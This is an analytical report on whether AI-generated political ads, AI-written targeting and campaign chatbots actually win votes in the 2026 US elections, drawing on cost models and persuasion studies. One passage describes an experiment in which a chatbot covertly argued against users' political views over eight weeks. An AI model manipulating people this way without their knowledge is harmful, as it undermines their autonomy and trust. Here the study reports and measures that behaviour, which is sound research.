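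Legal review takes ten of the 48 hours in Beverly Boy's schedule, and the company warns against skipping it to save time. Reviewers check the notice of who paid for the ad, any state-required wording, and the captions. For an AI-generated ad, they also have to decide whether it needs a disclosure label. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Stokes Concerns Among Political Voiceover Talent* reported that differences between state laws had made some ad makers wary of relying on AI.

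The campaign also has to approve the finished ad, and Blake notes that a candidate's spouse often has a say too. AI can make changes easier, since replacing a generated background doesn't require another shoot, but the campaign still has to wait for a busy candidate to watch the new version.

Some of the savings come from AI that voters never see or hear. Ad makers typically hire an actor to narrate a rough cut for the client before they record the final narration. Campaigns & Elections' *A Voice Talent Agency Shut Down. Its Owner Says AI Bears Blame* describes this work shifting to AI voices. The change saves some money without risking any votes, but it doesn't explain why campaigns use AI in the ads they air.

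An ad that uses AI isn't necessarily cheap. Jasmine Crockett, who ran in the Democratic Senate primary in Texas, released an ad that ended with her surrounded by what appeared to be an AI-generated crowd. When critics objected, her campaign replied that the ad had taken "hundreds of hours of real craft" and union labor, but didn't address whether it had used AI. Generating a crowd saves the trouble of gathering a real one, but it doesn't make the rest of the ad cheaper.

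### How much persuasion a campaign can give up

A campaign with a fixed budget can work out how much worse an AI-generated ad could be and still win as many votes as a conventional one. If the total budget for the ad is *B*, the campaign has *B* − *C* left for placement after producing a conventional ad at cost *C*, or *B* − *A* after producing an AI-generated one at cost *A*.

Suppose each dollar of placement wins *c* votes for the conventional ad and *a* votes for the AI-generated ad. The conventional ad then wins *c* × (*B* − *C*) votes and the AI-generated ad wins *a* × (*B* − *A*). The AI-generated ad is the better choice if

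*a* / *c* > (*B* − *C*) / (*B* − *A*).

For a Senate race, $50,000 is a reasonable production cost for a conventional ad, and $5,000 would cover some skilled labor on an AI-generated one. A total budget of $620,000, about the average placement spending per ad in the October count, would leave $570,000 to place the conventional ad or $615,000 to place the AI-generated one. The AI-generated ad could then be up to 7 percent less effective per dollar of placement and still have as much total effect. A budget of $60,000 would leave $10,000 or $55,000 for placement, so the AI-generated ad could be up to 82 percent less effective.

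The second result overstates AI's advantage for small campaigns, because a campaign with $60,000 would be foolish to spend $50,000 of it on filming and would buy a cheaper conventional ad instead. At Beverly Boy's prices for local races and the reported cost of Kalshi's ad, a much smaller drop in persuasiveness would cancel out the savings from using AI.

| Total budget | Conventional production cost | AI production cost | How much less effective the AI-generated ad can be |
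|---|---|---|---|
| $620,000 | $100,000 | $5,000 | 15% |
| $620,000 | $50,000 | $5,000 | 7% |
| $60,000 | $50,000 | $5,000 | 82% |
| $60,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 | 14% |
| $60,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 | 5% |
| $7,500 | $5,000 | $500 | 64% |

The benefit of cheaper production depends on how much of the budget filming would use. Adwave gives an example price of $25 per thousand viewers for streaming ads. At that price, a candidate with $7,500 who spends $5,000 on filming can show the ad 100,000 times, while one who spends $500 on an AI-generated ad can show it 280,000 times. For a candidate who can't afford filming, the AI-generated ad only has to work better than no ad.

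For a large advertiser, the gain is small. Saving $45,000 out of $620,000 buys about 8 percent more placement. In the earlier example of a House race, where an ad campaign won over 700 voters, the extra placement would win over about 55 more if the two ads are equally effective. That is worth having in a very close race.

The Ipsos study of consumer ads gives some reason to doubt that AI-generated ads work as well as filmed ones. It found a 12 percent gap in short-term sales impact. If that gap also applied to votes, which is far from certain, a Senate campaign spending $620,000 would do better to pay $50,000 for filming, while a local campaign choosing between a $10,000 shoot and a $2,000 AI-generated ad would do very slightly better with AI.

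Large campaigns that choose AI ads to save money can't easily measure whether those ads are less persuasive than their conventional ones. Hewitt and colleagues found that ads in 2020 races below the presidency moved an average of 1.2 percent of viewers. An ad that is 7 percent less effective would move about 1.1 percent. Using the same method as the earlier power calculation, a survey experiment would need about five million people per group to detect that difference reliably.

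The formula also assumes that every dollar of placement is worth the same, but the last $45,000 of a large ad buy probably wins fewer votes than the first, because most of the people it reaches have already seen the ad several times. The AI-generated ad would then have to be less than 7 percent worse to break even. This matters less for a small campaign whose voters have barely seen the ad.

If neither ad has any effect, both waste money, and the $45,000 saving helps only if the campaign keeps it or spends it on something that works.

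### Who benefits from the savings

Small campaigns have the most to gain, though vendors can overstate how much. Naffis describes a state assembly candidate with a total budget of $200,000 who could not justify the cost of producing two TV ads. At Beverly Boy's local prices, the two ads would cost $6,000 to $20,000, or 3 to 10 percent of the budget. That expense alone would probably not keep the candidate off television. Naffis also credits streaming, which lets campaigns buy small amounts of airtime aimed at particular voters, but warns that a small budget spread over too large an area does little good.

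The case is stronger for groups that wouldn't otherwise make video ads. Brady Smith, a Republican strategist, told Reuters that AI was cheap and accessible enough for down-ballot candidates and local political groups to use. The Reuters story in the Express Tribune cites three AI-generated ads that the Loudoun County Republicans released in February, all attacking Spanberger, who had taken office the month before. A county committee would have had trouble justifying a $10,000 shoot to attack a governor who was not on the ballot, but a video made from old portraits costs very little. If the committee posts the video without paying to promote it, production is the only cost, and the break-even formula no longer applies.

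Some of the savings may go to consultants instead of campaigns. *Agency Problems in Political Campaigns* (Martin and Peskowitz, 2017) found that TV airtime accounted for just over a quarter of spending by congressional campaigns from 2010 to 2014. The share rose to 47 percent when it included what media consultants charged to make and place the ads. If a consultant uses AI instead of a film crew to make an ad for $5,000 but still charges the campaign $50,000, the consultant keeps the whole saving, and the campaign has no financial reason to accept a less effective ad.

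Consultants can benefit even if they pass the savings on. Martin and Peskowitz cite a survey in which 54 percent of consultants said they often charged a percentage of what the client spent. If the percentage applies only to airtime, moving $45,000 from production to airtime raises the consultant's commission. Consultants may therefore recommend AI even if it doesn't win their clients more votes.

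Martin and Peskowitz also found that consultants charged higher markups to Republicans than to Democrats, and to political action committees than to candidates. Republicans sponsored most of the known AI-generated ads of 2026, and super PACs paid for much of the Senate advertising. This overlap may help explain why sponsors keep buying AI-generated ads that bring them little benefit, but it is only suggestive because the markup data are more than a decade old and don't cover AI.

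### What speed is worth

Naffis argues that a campaign using AI no longer has to wait weeks for a production company to make an ad about breaking news. That may be true for a first-time candidate, but large campaigns had stopped waiting that long by 2008. That year, the political scientist Larry Sabato said in TV Technology's *The Political TV Advertising Lifecycle* that making an ad and getting it to TV stations took a week or more in 1981, but that presidential campaigns could by then do it overnight, or put an ad on YouTube in about an hour. They worked from archives of speeches, news clips and stock footage, and recorded new narration.

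AI also does not shorten the wait for airtime. A media buyer told TV Technology that a new ad could be on the air within 48 hours of the campaign's request, sometimes within 24. In Beverly Boy's schedule, legal review and delivery take another 18 hours. On that schedule, an ad maker who could generate the pictures instantly would still need most of a day to get an ad ready for television, and perhaps a day or two more to get it on the air. The time saved matters more online, where the campaign can post the ad once it approves it.

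AI saves the most time when the campaign wants a scene that nobody has filmed. Ken Paxton's campaign released an AI-generated ad showing John Cornyn, his opponent in the Republican Senate primary, dancing with Crockett. Cornyn's campaign answered with an AI-generated ad of Paxton driving a convertible with women labeled "Mistress #1" and "Mistress #2". Filming that scene would have required a car, actors and someone who looked like Paxton. Without AI, the campaign could have made the same accusation overnight by having a narrator read news reports of the infidelity allegations over photographs, but the ad would probably have been less amusing.

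Local groups may gain more speed than national ones because they have no archives or crews on standby. One of the Loudoun County ads mixed real footage of Spanberger's response to Donald Trump's State of the Union address with AI-generated video of her appearing to promise "commie socialist Marxism" and "gun grabs". Trump gave the address on February 24, and Reuters dates the ads to February, so the committee released this one within four days, which is quick for a county party, though slow for a presidential campaign.

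A faster response is worth more near election day. Suppose a conventional ad takes two days to make, an AI-generated ad takes one, and both take two more days to get on the air. If the opponent attacks five days before the election, the conventional response airs for one day and the AI-generated response for two. If the attack comes six weeks before, they air for 38 and 39 days. Even near election day, the advantage may be smaller than it looks, because a campaign with one day left can buy more showings for that day if stations still have airtime to sell.

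Persuasion also fades quickly, according to the research that Coppock, Green and Porter cite. An ad that answers an attack in the summer will have lost most of its direct effect by November, whether it came out one day after the attack or three. A fast response could still help if it stops donors and reporters from accepting the attack as true, but that idea is based on strategists' experience rather than measured votes. To measure the value of speed separately from the value of the ad, a campaign would have to release the same response at different times in randomly chosen places, and few campaigns under attack would agree to delay their answer.

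## The case from volume and targeting

A campaign that can make an ad for a few hundred dollars can make ten or a hundred versions, test them on voters and air the most persuasive. It can also target its ads, using data about voters to show each version to the group most likely to respond to it. Testing helps if some ads work better than others on voters in general, and targeting helps if different groups respond best to different ads.

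### Testing many versions

A campaign might start with one accusation, such as that an opponent voted to cut hospital funding, and use AI to vary the narrator, the setting and the opening line. A testing firm then compares the versions in a randomized survey, and the campaign airs the one with the best result, or makes new variations on it and tests again. Online, the campaign can instead run several versions at once and move money to whichever gets the best response. But platforms measure clicks and viewing time, and an ad that people click on may not change their votes.

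Campaigns tested ads this way before they had generative AI. According to Hewitt and colleagues, Swayable tested ads in 6 of the 30 toss-up House races in 2018 and 20 of the 36 in 2022. Swayable says in *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* that it ran tests for the great majority of battleground congressional campaigns in 2025. AI lets campaigns make more versions of an ad for the same money.

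Testing is useful because people are bad at guessing which ads work. Stafford argues in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that young, highly political campaign staffers mistake what works on them for what works on swing voters. If that's right, a consultant who generates a hundred versions and picks a favorite may do little better than one who picks at random.

The possible gain depends on how much the versions' true effects vary. If those effects follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 versions averages 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 about 2.5. For 2020 races below the presidency, where the average effect was 1.2 points and the standard deviation 0.5, the best of 10 ads would move vote choice by about 2.0 points and the best of 100 by about 2.5. The first 10 versions add 0.8 points to the average effect, and the next 90 add only 0.5 more.

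An ad that moves 2.0 points instead of 1.2 is about two-thirds more effective, and that gain is worth far more to a Senate campaign than the money saved by not filming. But the figure of 0.5 is uncertain. Hewitt and colleagues' 95 percent confidence interval runs from zero to 0.85 points, and at zero all ads would be equally effective, so a campaign would gain nothing by testing them.

### Noisy tests

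A campaign sees test results rather than true effects, so the version that wins the test may just have had a lucky sample. If *τ* is the standard deviation of the true effects and *s* is the standard error of each version's result, the winner's true advantage over the average version is on average

*E* × *τ*² / √(*τ*² + *s*²),

where *E* is 1.5 for ten versions and 2.5 for a hundred. With a perfect test, *s* is zero and the advantage is *E* × *τ*. As *s* grows, luck accounts for more of the winner's lead.

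The table uses this formula with *τ* at 0.5 points. It assumes that the survey asks about vote choice before and after the ad, again with a correlation of 0.9, which makes *s* about 22/√*n* points for *n* people per version. The price of $2.50 per person comes from Hewitt and colleagues.

| Versions | People per version | Survey cost | Winner's true advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | $5,000 | 0.24 points |
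| 10 | 2,000 | $50,000 | 0.55 points |
| 100 | 200 | $50,000 | 0.39 points |
| 100 | 2,000 | $500,000 | 0.90 points |
| 10 | Perfect test | – | 0.77 points |
| 100 | Perfect test | – | 1.25 points |

AI lowers the cost of making ads but not the cost of surveying people to test them. A campaign with $50,000 for surveys does better testing ten versions of an ad than a hundred, even if the other ninety cost nothing to make. Dividing the same 20,000 respondents among more versions makes each result noisier, and beyond a certain point the extra noise outweighs the benefit of having more versions to choose from.

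The campaign may not notice that its test is noisy. With 100 versions and 200 people for each, the winner would appear to beat the average by about 4 points, ten times its true advantage. The tests in Hewitt and colleagues' archive averaged 348 to 717 people per ad, depending on the type of race, so real tests are often closer to the noisy rows of the table. Swayable says its top 10 percent of ads persuade voters whatever the topic. Some of those ads are probably very good, but the top tenth of any set of noisy results would look impressive even if all the ads worked equally well.

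Simulated respondents, like those the ad maker Trent Wisecup consults, could remove the main remaining cost. But they would have to predict half-point differences between ads, and a campaign could check their predictions only by running the large surveys it was trying to avoid.

### What testing gains a campaign

Hewitt and colleagues used their archive to simulate how much a Senate campaign should spend on testing. They varied the number of ads the campaign made, the number of people it surveyed, and its media budget, which ranged from $500,000 to $5 million. For each scenario, they simulated 10,000 experiments, had the campaign air the ad that tested best, and counted the votes the rest of the budget would win. They assumed that making an ad costs $15,000 and that ordinary advertising wins one net vote for every $200, an estimate from earlier research on television ads.

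The best strategy was to spend about 10 to 13 percent of the media budget on testing, including the cost of making the extra ads. This gained 1,581 votes for a campaign with $1 million and 15,197 for one with $5 million. The larger campaign gained almost ten times as many votes on five times the budget because it could afford a better test and then show the winning ad to more people. When the simulated ads barely differed, the best strategy was to spend nothing on testing.

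Those simulations use the price of conventional ads. The next table shows how the results change if AI-generated versions cost $1,000 each. It uses the formula above, a budget of $1 million, and a survey of 20,000 people for every plan that includes a test.

| Plan | Left for airtime | Winner's advantage over an average filmed ad | Net votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filmed ad, no test | $985,000 | None | 4,900 |
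| Best of five filmed ads | $875,000 | 40% | 6,100 |
| Best of ten AI-generated ads that vary as much as filmed ones | $940,000 | 46% | 6,900 |
| Best of ten AI-generated ads that vary half as much | $940,000 | 15% | 5,400 |

In the third plan, the campaign wins about 700 more votes with AI-generated ads than it would with five filmed ads, mostly because it has more money left for airtime. That gain disappears if AI-generated ads are on average 11 percent less persuasive than filmed ones. Ipsos measured a similar gap, 12 percent, in the short-term sales impact of consumer ads.

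The last row is the more likely outcome for a campaign that uses AI carelessly. The ads in the Swayable archive came from different organizations and made different arguments, which is good reason to expect their effects to differ. A hundred versions of one script, with only the narrator or background changed, probably differ much less. The campaign would gain more from five AI-generated ads with different arguments than from fifty with the same one.

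All these figures also depend on the assumption that the best ad in a survey is the best ad on television. Hewitt and colleagues say that nobody had tested whether ads' effects shrink proportionally from surveys to television, and a strong immediate effect could fade faster than a weaker one. But when they reanalyzed studies that tested policy ads twice, six months apart, the ads that did better the first time tended to do better the second time.

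### Different ads for different voters

American campaigns know a lot about individual voters. State voter files list each person's name, address, and the elections they voted in, and many also list party registration. Campaigns and parties add consumer data, canvassing answers, donation records, and scores that estimate how likely each person is to vote or to support the candidate.

How precisely a campaign can target its ads depends on where it advertises. Broadcast stations show everyone the same ad, while streaming services can match ads to particular households. In 2020, Google stopped election advertisers from using voter records or political affiliation to choose an audience, which left them with little besides age, gender and location. Meta removed targeting categories based on political beliefs in 2022 but still let advertisers upload lists of people they wanted to reach.

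Much targeting needs only one ad. A campaign saves money by not paying to reach people who live outside the district or would never vote for its candidate. Hewitt and colleagues found some evidence that ads move independents more than partisans, so a campaign might also concentrate on independents. Generative AI helps only if the campaign wants to show them a different ad from the one it shows everyone else.

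*Experiments through 2024*

The most useful comparison for a campaign is between targeted ads and the single ad that tests best with everyone. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues made this comparison in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023). They first tested messages about policy issues to learn which worked on whom. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they then divided more than 5,000 people into four groups. One group saw messages chosen to suit their age, gender and party, one saw messages picked at random, one saw the best message overall, and a control group got only the facts.

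Targeted messages did better than both alternatives, but the benefit varied widely between the two policies in the study and was smaller in a second experiment on a less common campaign situation. Matching messages to one attribute worked as well as matching them to several. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News, "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works," referring to targeting on many attributes. A campaign that made one ad for Democrats and another for Republicans would have gotten the full benefit, and it could afford two ads without AI.

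Tappin and his colleagues chose among existing messages, whereas a language model can write a new one for each person. The University of Oxford (2024) gave two examples of people who could be targeted this way: a 28-year-old liberal woman with a college degree and a 61-year-old religious conservative man who finished only high school. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested this approach in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. Their web application collected each person's demographic and political details and had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, write them a message in real time.

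The targeted messages moved opinion by 4.83 points and the untargeted ones by 6.20. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.226), so targeting may not have done any harm. But the P value implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3.6 points worse to 0.9 points better with targeting. The experiment is therefore consistent with only a small benefit from targeting, at most about a seventh of the untargeted messages' effect.

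*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, from the same year, is the main evidence on the other side. In its four studies, people found AI-written political ads more persuasive when the ads matched their personality. Personality might matter even though age and party don't. But a campaign can look up a voter's party, whereas it has to guess their personality from what they read or post, and if it guesses wrong, the voter gets an ad meant for someone else.

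*Work from 2025 and 2026*

More capable models haven't made targeting much more effective. Argyle and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of using AI to argue against people's views on an issue, some with customized messages and some without. All four changed minds, but customized messages did little better than a generic one. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a larger study led by Hackenburg, found that personalization mattered less than how developers trained and instructed the model.

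Targeting may be more useful for getting supporters to vote than for changing minds. In UC Irvine's *New California platform uses AI to help campaigns better reach voters* (2026), the political scientist Michael Tesler says that better microtargeting should be "a real benefit for campaigns in terms of mobilization". A campaign telling people where their polling place is has reason to send different messages to different people, and the persuasion experiments didn't test this use of targeting.

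Targeting also makes the testing problem worse. With 20,000 respondents, a campaign can show each of ten versions to 2,000 people. To find the best version for each of four voter groups, it has only 500 people per version in each group, and it will often choose the wrong ad for a group.

### Whether campaigns did this in 2026

The Wesleyan Media Project's October count of 220 AI-generated ads seems too low to indicate mass production. A hundred versions of one sponsor's ad would have made up almost half the list. Sponsors spent an average of about $620,000 to place each ad, which suggests that they put a lot of money behind individual ads rather than a little behind each of many.

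This is better evidence about targeting than about testing. A campaign that targets has to air its different versions, so researchers can in principle find them. A campaign that generates a hundred versions, tests them and airs only the best adds just one ad to the count, so any number of the 220 ads could have been produced this way.

The count could also miss a lot of targeting. If a campaign spent $300 on each of fifty Facebook ads that differed only in a generated background, the Wesleyan team would probably find none of them. Researchers could search Meta's and Google's public archives of political ads for groups of nearly identical videos. Until someone does, it's reasonable to believe that few large sponsors aired many versions, but to remain unsure about small digital buys.

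Spending records are weak evidence of how much campaigns use AI to make ads. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that 39 congressional candidates disclosed paying for OpenAI subscriptions. The number is small, but consultants make most ads, and their subscriptions don't appear under the candidate's name. The 39 campaigns could also have used their own subscriptions to write emails instead of making ads.

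### AI that talks with voters

According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), a growing number of campaigns tried AI chatbots that text with voters using campaign-approved material. The chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what people care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in West Virginia, described himself as "personally pretty against AI" but used a chatbot after deciding it could help voters feel heard.

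Deseret News (2026) reports that one vendor, Convos, sends mass texts in the hope that people will reply. Its AI answers the replies using the candidate's website, past remarks and talking points, and voters can text the same number with more questions for the rest of the campaign.

AI can also make phone calls. Shamaine Daniels, a Democratic House candidate in Pennsylvania, used an AI caller named Ashley as early as 2023. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the law on robocalls, which generally requires the recipient's consent. The ruling makes it much harder to cold-call cell phones legally, and may be one reason the 2026 experiments mostly used texts.

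People who say that AI is persuasive are often thinking of research on these conversations, which are not AI-generated ads in the Wesleyan count's sense of the term.

*How persuasive the conversations are*

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people in Britain. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after chatting with a persuader, without knowing whether it was a human or an AI.

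The human persuaders included the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for cash bonuses. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

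AI's advantage seems to come from writing more, and faster. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to the debaters' length and speed, its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Across all the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

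When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect among those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Experiments on elections have also found effects. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe one in which about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that chatbots often moved opposition voters by 10 points or more across experiments in four countries. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on behavior as well as opinion.

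All these participants had agreed to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for their own purposes for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the person's view of a certain economic policy whenever it came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third did the same and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

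Eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. A chatbot can be very persuasive once someone chooses to argue with it, but it can't make them do so. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies.

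### Why these results don't carry over to video ads

A 30-second ad has room for about 75 spoken words. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a typical conversation had six exchanges, so the AI wrote roughly 1,800 words. If AI's main advantage is that it persuades by supplying dozens of claims, it loses that advantage in an ad. An AI-written script will contain two or three claims, as a consultant's would.

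Ads also can't reply to people, as chatbots can. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that conversation was 41 percent more persuasive than a single AI-written message with one model and 52 percent more with another. Judging by these figures, the single message still moved opinion by about 7 points, so the lack of conversation explains only part of the gap between chatbots and ads. But participants read that message as part of a study, and it was about a policy rather than a candidate. Campaign ads usually have to change people's views about whom they'll vote for, which are firmer.

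Attention is probably the largest difference. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were paid, and their policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers say this would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. A voter who sees an ad during a football game didn't choose to watch it and may not be paying attention. The researchers also cite recent work in which video was slightly more persuasive than text, so the video format itself isn't the obstacle.

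Attention limits AI texting too. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) points out that a message has to reach voters before they can accept it, and that a fair comparison with ordinary campaigning has to count both steps. If a campaign texts 100,000 people, 1 percent of them have a real conversation, and the chatbot wins over 4 percent of those, the campaign gains 40 voters. By the conversion factor in *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, an average ad from 2020 that reached the same 100,000 people would win over about 15. Texting looks better on these numbers, but the 1 percent is a guess, and the 4 percent depends on people who get an unexpected text responding like paid volunteers.

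AI-generated campaign texts may not persuade many voters. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* reports that many voters have begun to tune out campaign texts, although the startup says some people have longer conversations when they know they're texting with an AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) found that people in the US and UK considered outreach less acceptable, and more of a threat to their freedom, when its purpose was to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot persuades people less when they know it is meant to persuade them, and most people who get a campaign text will already know that.

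Two weeks after the midterms, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there was still no evidence of AI persuading people outside of studies. In September, Simon (2026) had argued more mildly in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that real-world influence may be harder to achieve. Campaigns could settle the question for texting fairly cheaply by sending the chatbot's texts to a random half of their list and surveying both halves before the election, counting everyone they texted and not just the people who replied.

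## The case from attention, news coverage and donations

An ad that changes nobody's mind can still help its sponsor if people share it, reporters cover it or supporters send money because of it. In June, FiftyPlusOne speculated that AI-generated campaign videos appeal less to ordinary voters than to online influencers who already like the candidate. When these influencers share the videos, it suggested, they can bring in donations and followers and raise the candidate's national profile.

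A randomized ad test would miss these benefits because it only measures how viewers answer a survey. But views only help win elections if they lead to money, volunteers or turnout, and viewers outside the district can't vote there. Spencer Pratt's campaign for mayor of Los Angeles is the best-documented example, because his AI videos drew millions of views and his campaign had to report its donations.

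### The Pratt videos

Pratt became famous on *The Hills*, an MTV reality show, and lost his house in the 2025 Palisades Fire. Blood and Bahr (2026), in *The rise and fall of 'The Hills' star Spencer Pratt's improbable campaign*, wrote that his celebrity and his supporters' AI videos fueled his candidacy, which also reflected frustration over homelessness, crime and decay. In Los Angeles's nonpartisan primary, the top two candidates advance to a November runoff if nobody wins a majority.

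In the best-known video, Pratt arrives as Batman to save a burning city from the incumbent, Karen Bass, who looks like the Joker. According to TheWrap's *AI-Generated Spencer Pratt Ad Sees Gavin Newsom Eat Cake*, the AI filmmaker Charles Curran made the video and Pratt reposted it, though his campaign said it had not commissioned it. Damilare Sonoiki, a former writer for *The Simpsons*, made a series in which women leaving a Pilates class guiltily admit that they are voting for Pratt. Washington Monthly identified one AI video that the campaign itself appears to have produced, a parody of a Bass attack ad.

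The filmmakers had their own reasons to seek attention. In April, Pirate Wires' *The AI Filmmaker Outrunning Hollywood* (2026) reported that Curran's short films had drawn tens of millions of views and earned $27,000 from X in two weeks. Such a video can bring its maker attention and money even if it does nothing for the candidate. A fan's video costs the campaign nothing, so even a small benefit makes it worth reposting.

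### Views

People share funny or outrageous videos, and AI lets an unpaid supporter make scenes that would otherwise need a film crew. Schneid (2026), in *These Strange A.I. Videos Boosted Spencer Pratt's Campaign*, reported that the Batman video had more than 5 million views on X and the Pilates video nearly 2 million. By comparison, about 854,000 people voted in the mayoral primary.

For a campaign, a video succeeds if it is seen by people who can vote in the race or might donate to it. The public view counts don't show how many viewers lived in Los Angeles, and they can include several views by the same person. Jeb Bush, the former governor of Florida, shared the Batman video and called it "maybe the best political ad of the year."

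The views alone were probably not worth much. At $25 per thousand, Adwave's example price for streaming ads, 5 million showings would cost $125,000. But a campaign can limit streaming ads to its own city. If a tenth of the Batman video's views came from Los Angeles, which is only a guess, Pratt could have bought as many local showings for $12,500. A view on X may also last only a moment.

Karen North, a communication professor at the University of Southern California, told Schneid that people suspect platforms such as TikTok of boosting AI-made content. If they are right, AI videos would have an advantage over filmed ones, but North did not describe a measured effect.

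### News coverage

Campaigns use the term "earned media" for news coverage and sharing that they don't pay for. A strange video can earn coverage because it gives reporters something new to write about and a clip to show. The Batman video did, and CBS News' *AI video featuring LA mayoral candidate Spencer Pratt sparks debate* was a story about the video itself. *AI has invaded the L.A. mayor's race* (2026) reported that some political experts thought Pratt's supporters had created buzz around his campaign and his message.

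Coverage helps a campaign if it reaches local voters and carries the campaign's message. The CBS story described Bass as a Joker-like villain, which presumably pleased Pratt's supporters, but its subject was AI's role in politics rather than homelessness or the fire. The videos also gave Pratt's opponents something to mock. A Bass spokesperson said, "his supporters are AI cartoons, and we have real Angelenos," according to Fox News' *Spencer Pratt blasts failed Democrats on crime, homelessness* (2026). Nithya Raman, the city councilmember competing with Pratt for second place, ended an ad with "No AI was used in the making of this video."

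Some of the coverage would have come without AI. Pratt was a reality television villain running for mayor after losing his home, which gave reporters good reason to write about him. One national story, *Los Angeles may have its own Zohran* (Cooper, 2026), opened with his role on *The Hills*.

Later campaigns will probably get less coverage for similar videos, because AI-generated ads became much more common during 2026 and reporters are unlikely to write a story about each one.

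### Donations

Attention from outside the district can help a candidate mainly through donations. A viewer in Texas can't vote in Los Angeles but can give money, which the campaign can spend on reaching people who do vote there. The measure of success is how much an ad raises beyond its cost and what supporters would have given anyway.

Pratt's fundraising did rise sharply. Before the surge, his campaign had raised just over $530,000 for the year, according to TheWrap's *Karen Bass Trails LA Mayoral Competitors in 2026 Campaign Fundraising* (2026). Between April 19 and May 16 it raised another $2.72 million, nearly ten times as much as Bass did, according to *Spencer Pratt leads field in mayoral campaign contributions* (2026). The table combines that article's figures with polls by the Berkeley Institute of Governmental Studies and the primary result.

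| | Pratt | Bass | Raman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised April 19 to May 16 | $2.72 million | $283,000 | $401,000 |
| Raised in donations under $100, same period | $671,000 | under $2,900 | under $24,000 |
| Total from Los Angeles County residents | $1.1 million | $2.29 million | $731,000 |
| Share of donors with California addresses | 67% | 84% | 86% |
| Support in mid-March poll | 14% | 25% | 17% |
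| Support in late May poll | 22% | 26% | 25% |
| Vote in June 2 primary | 25.5% | 34.3% | 29.0% |

It is unclear what prompted the small donations, though they look like the result of online attention. Each was under $100, so the $671,000 represents more than 6,700 donations. Pratt told Fox News that the money came in "right after the debate", which was on May 6, and that much of it came from people who had moved away from Los Angeles. But a candidate would rather credit his debate performance than a fan's cartoon, so his account is only weak evidence that the videos didn't prompt the donations. *Spencer Pratt leads field in mayoral campaign contributions* instead credits his fame and support from Republicans, including Donald Trump.

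The four-week total can't separate these causes. Campaigns have to itemize larger donations, so someone could check whether those jumped after the debate or after a particular video. A campaign could get a better answer by posting a different donation link with each video and comparing how much each link raises, although some of those donors might have given anyway.

Viral videos also weren't necessary for raising money nationally. Bass and Pratt each raised about $940,000 from other states. Raman raised much less than either, but her donations qualified her for $1.26 million in public matching funds under local rules.

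Even if the videos brought in the whole $2.72 million, the money might not have been enough to get Pratt into the runoff. Hewitt and colleagues assumed in their simulations that ordinary advertising wins one net vote for every $200. At that rate, $2.72 million would win 13,600 votes, but Pratt finished 29,804 behind Raman. The rate could be quite different in a city primary, where voters can't rely on party labels. But the money also came late. Pratt still had $1.42 million unspent on May 16, when people were already mailing in their ballots, and the Republican consultant Mike Murphy wondered why the campaign hadn't spent more of it a week earlier.

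### Followers and enthusiasm

New followers are useful to a campaign because they may see its later posts without the campaign paying to reach them. The videos would succeed in this way if they attracted followers who can vote in the race, or who go on to donate or volunteer. Schneid reported that Pratt had more than a million followers on X, more than the number of people who voted in the primary. Many had probably followed him because of his television career, and the total doesn't show how many the videos added. A larger following could also help Pratt's later career in politics or entertainment, but that would benefit him rather than the donors who paid for the campaign.

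The videos may also have energized people who already supported Pratt. Rick Klein, ABC News' Washington bureau chief, argued in ABC7's *LA mayor's race* that supporters who make their own videos are "buying into a campaign" in a way that feels authentic to voters who grew up with user-generated content. This is an observer's view, and it applies most directly to the few people who made videos, not the millions who watched. If the enthusiasm spread to viewers, it should show up as more volunteers or higher turnout among Pratt's likely supporters.

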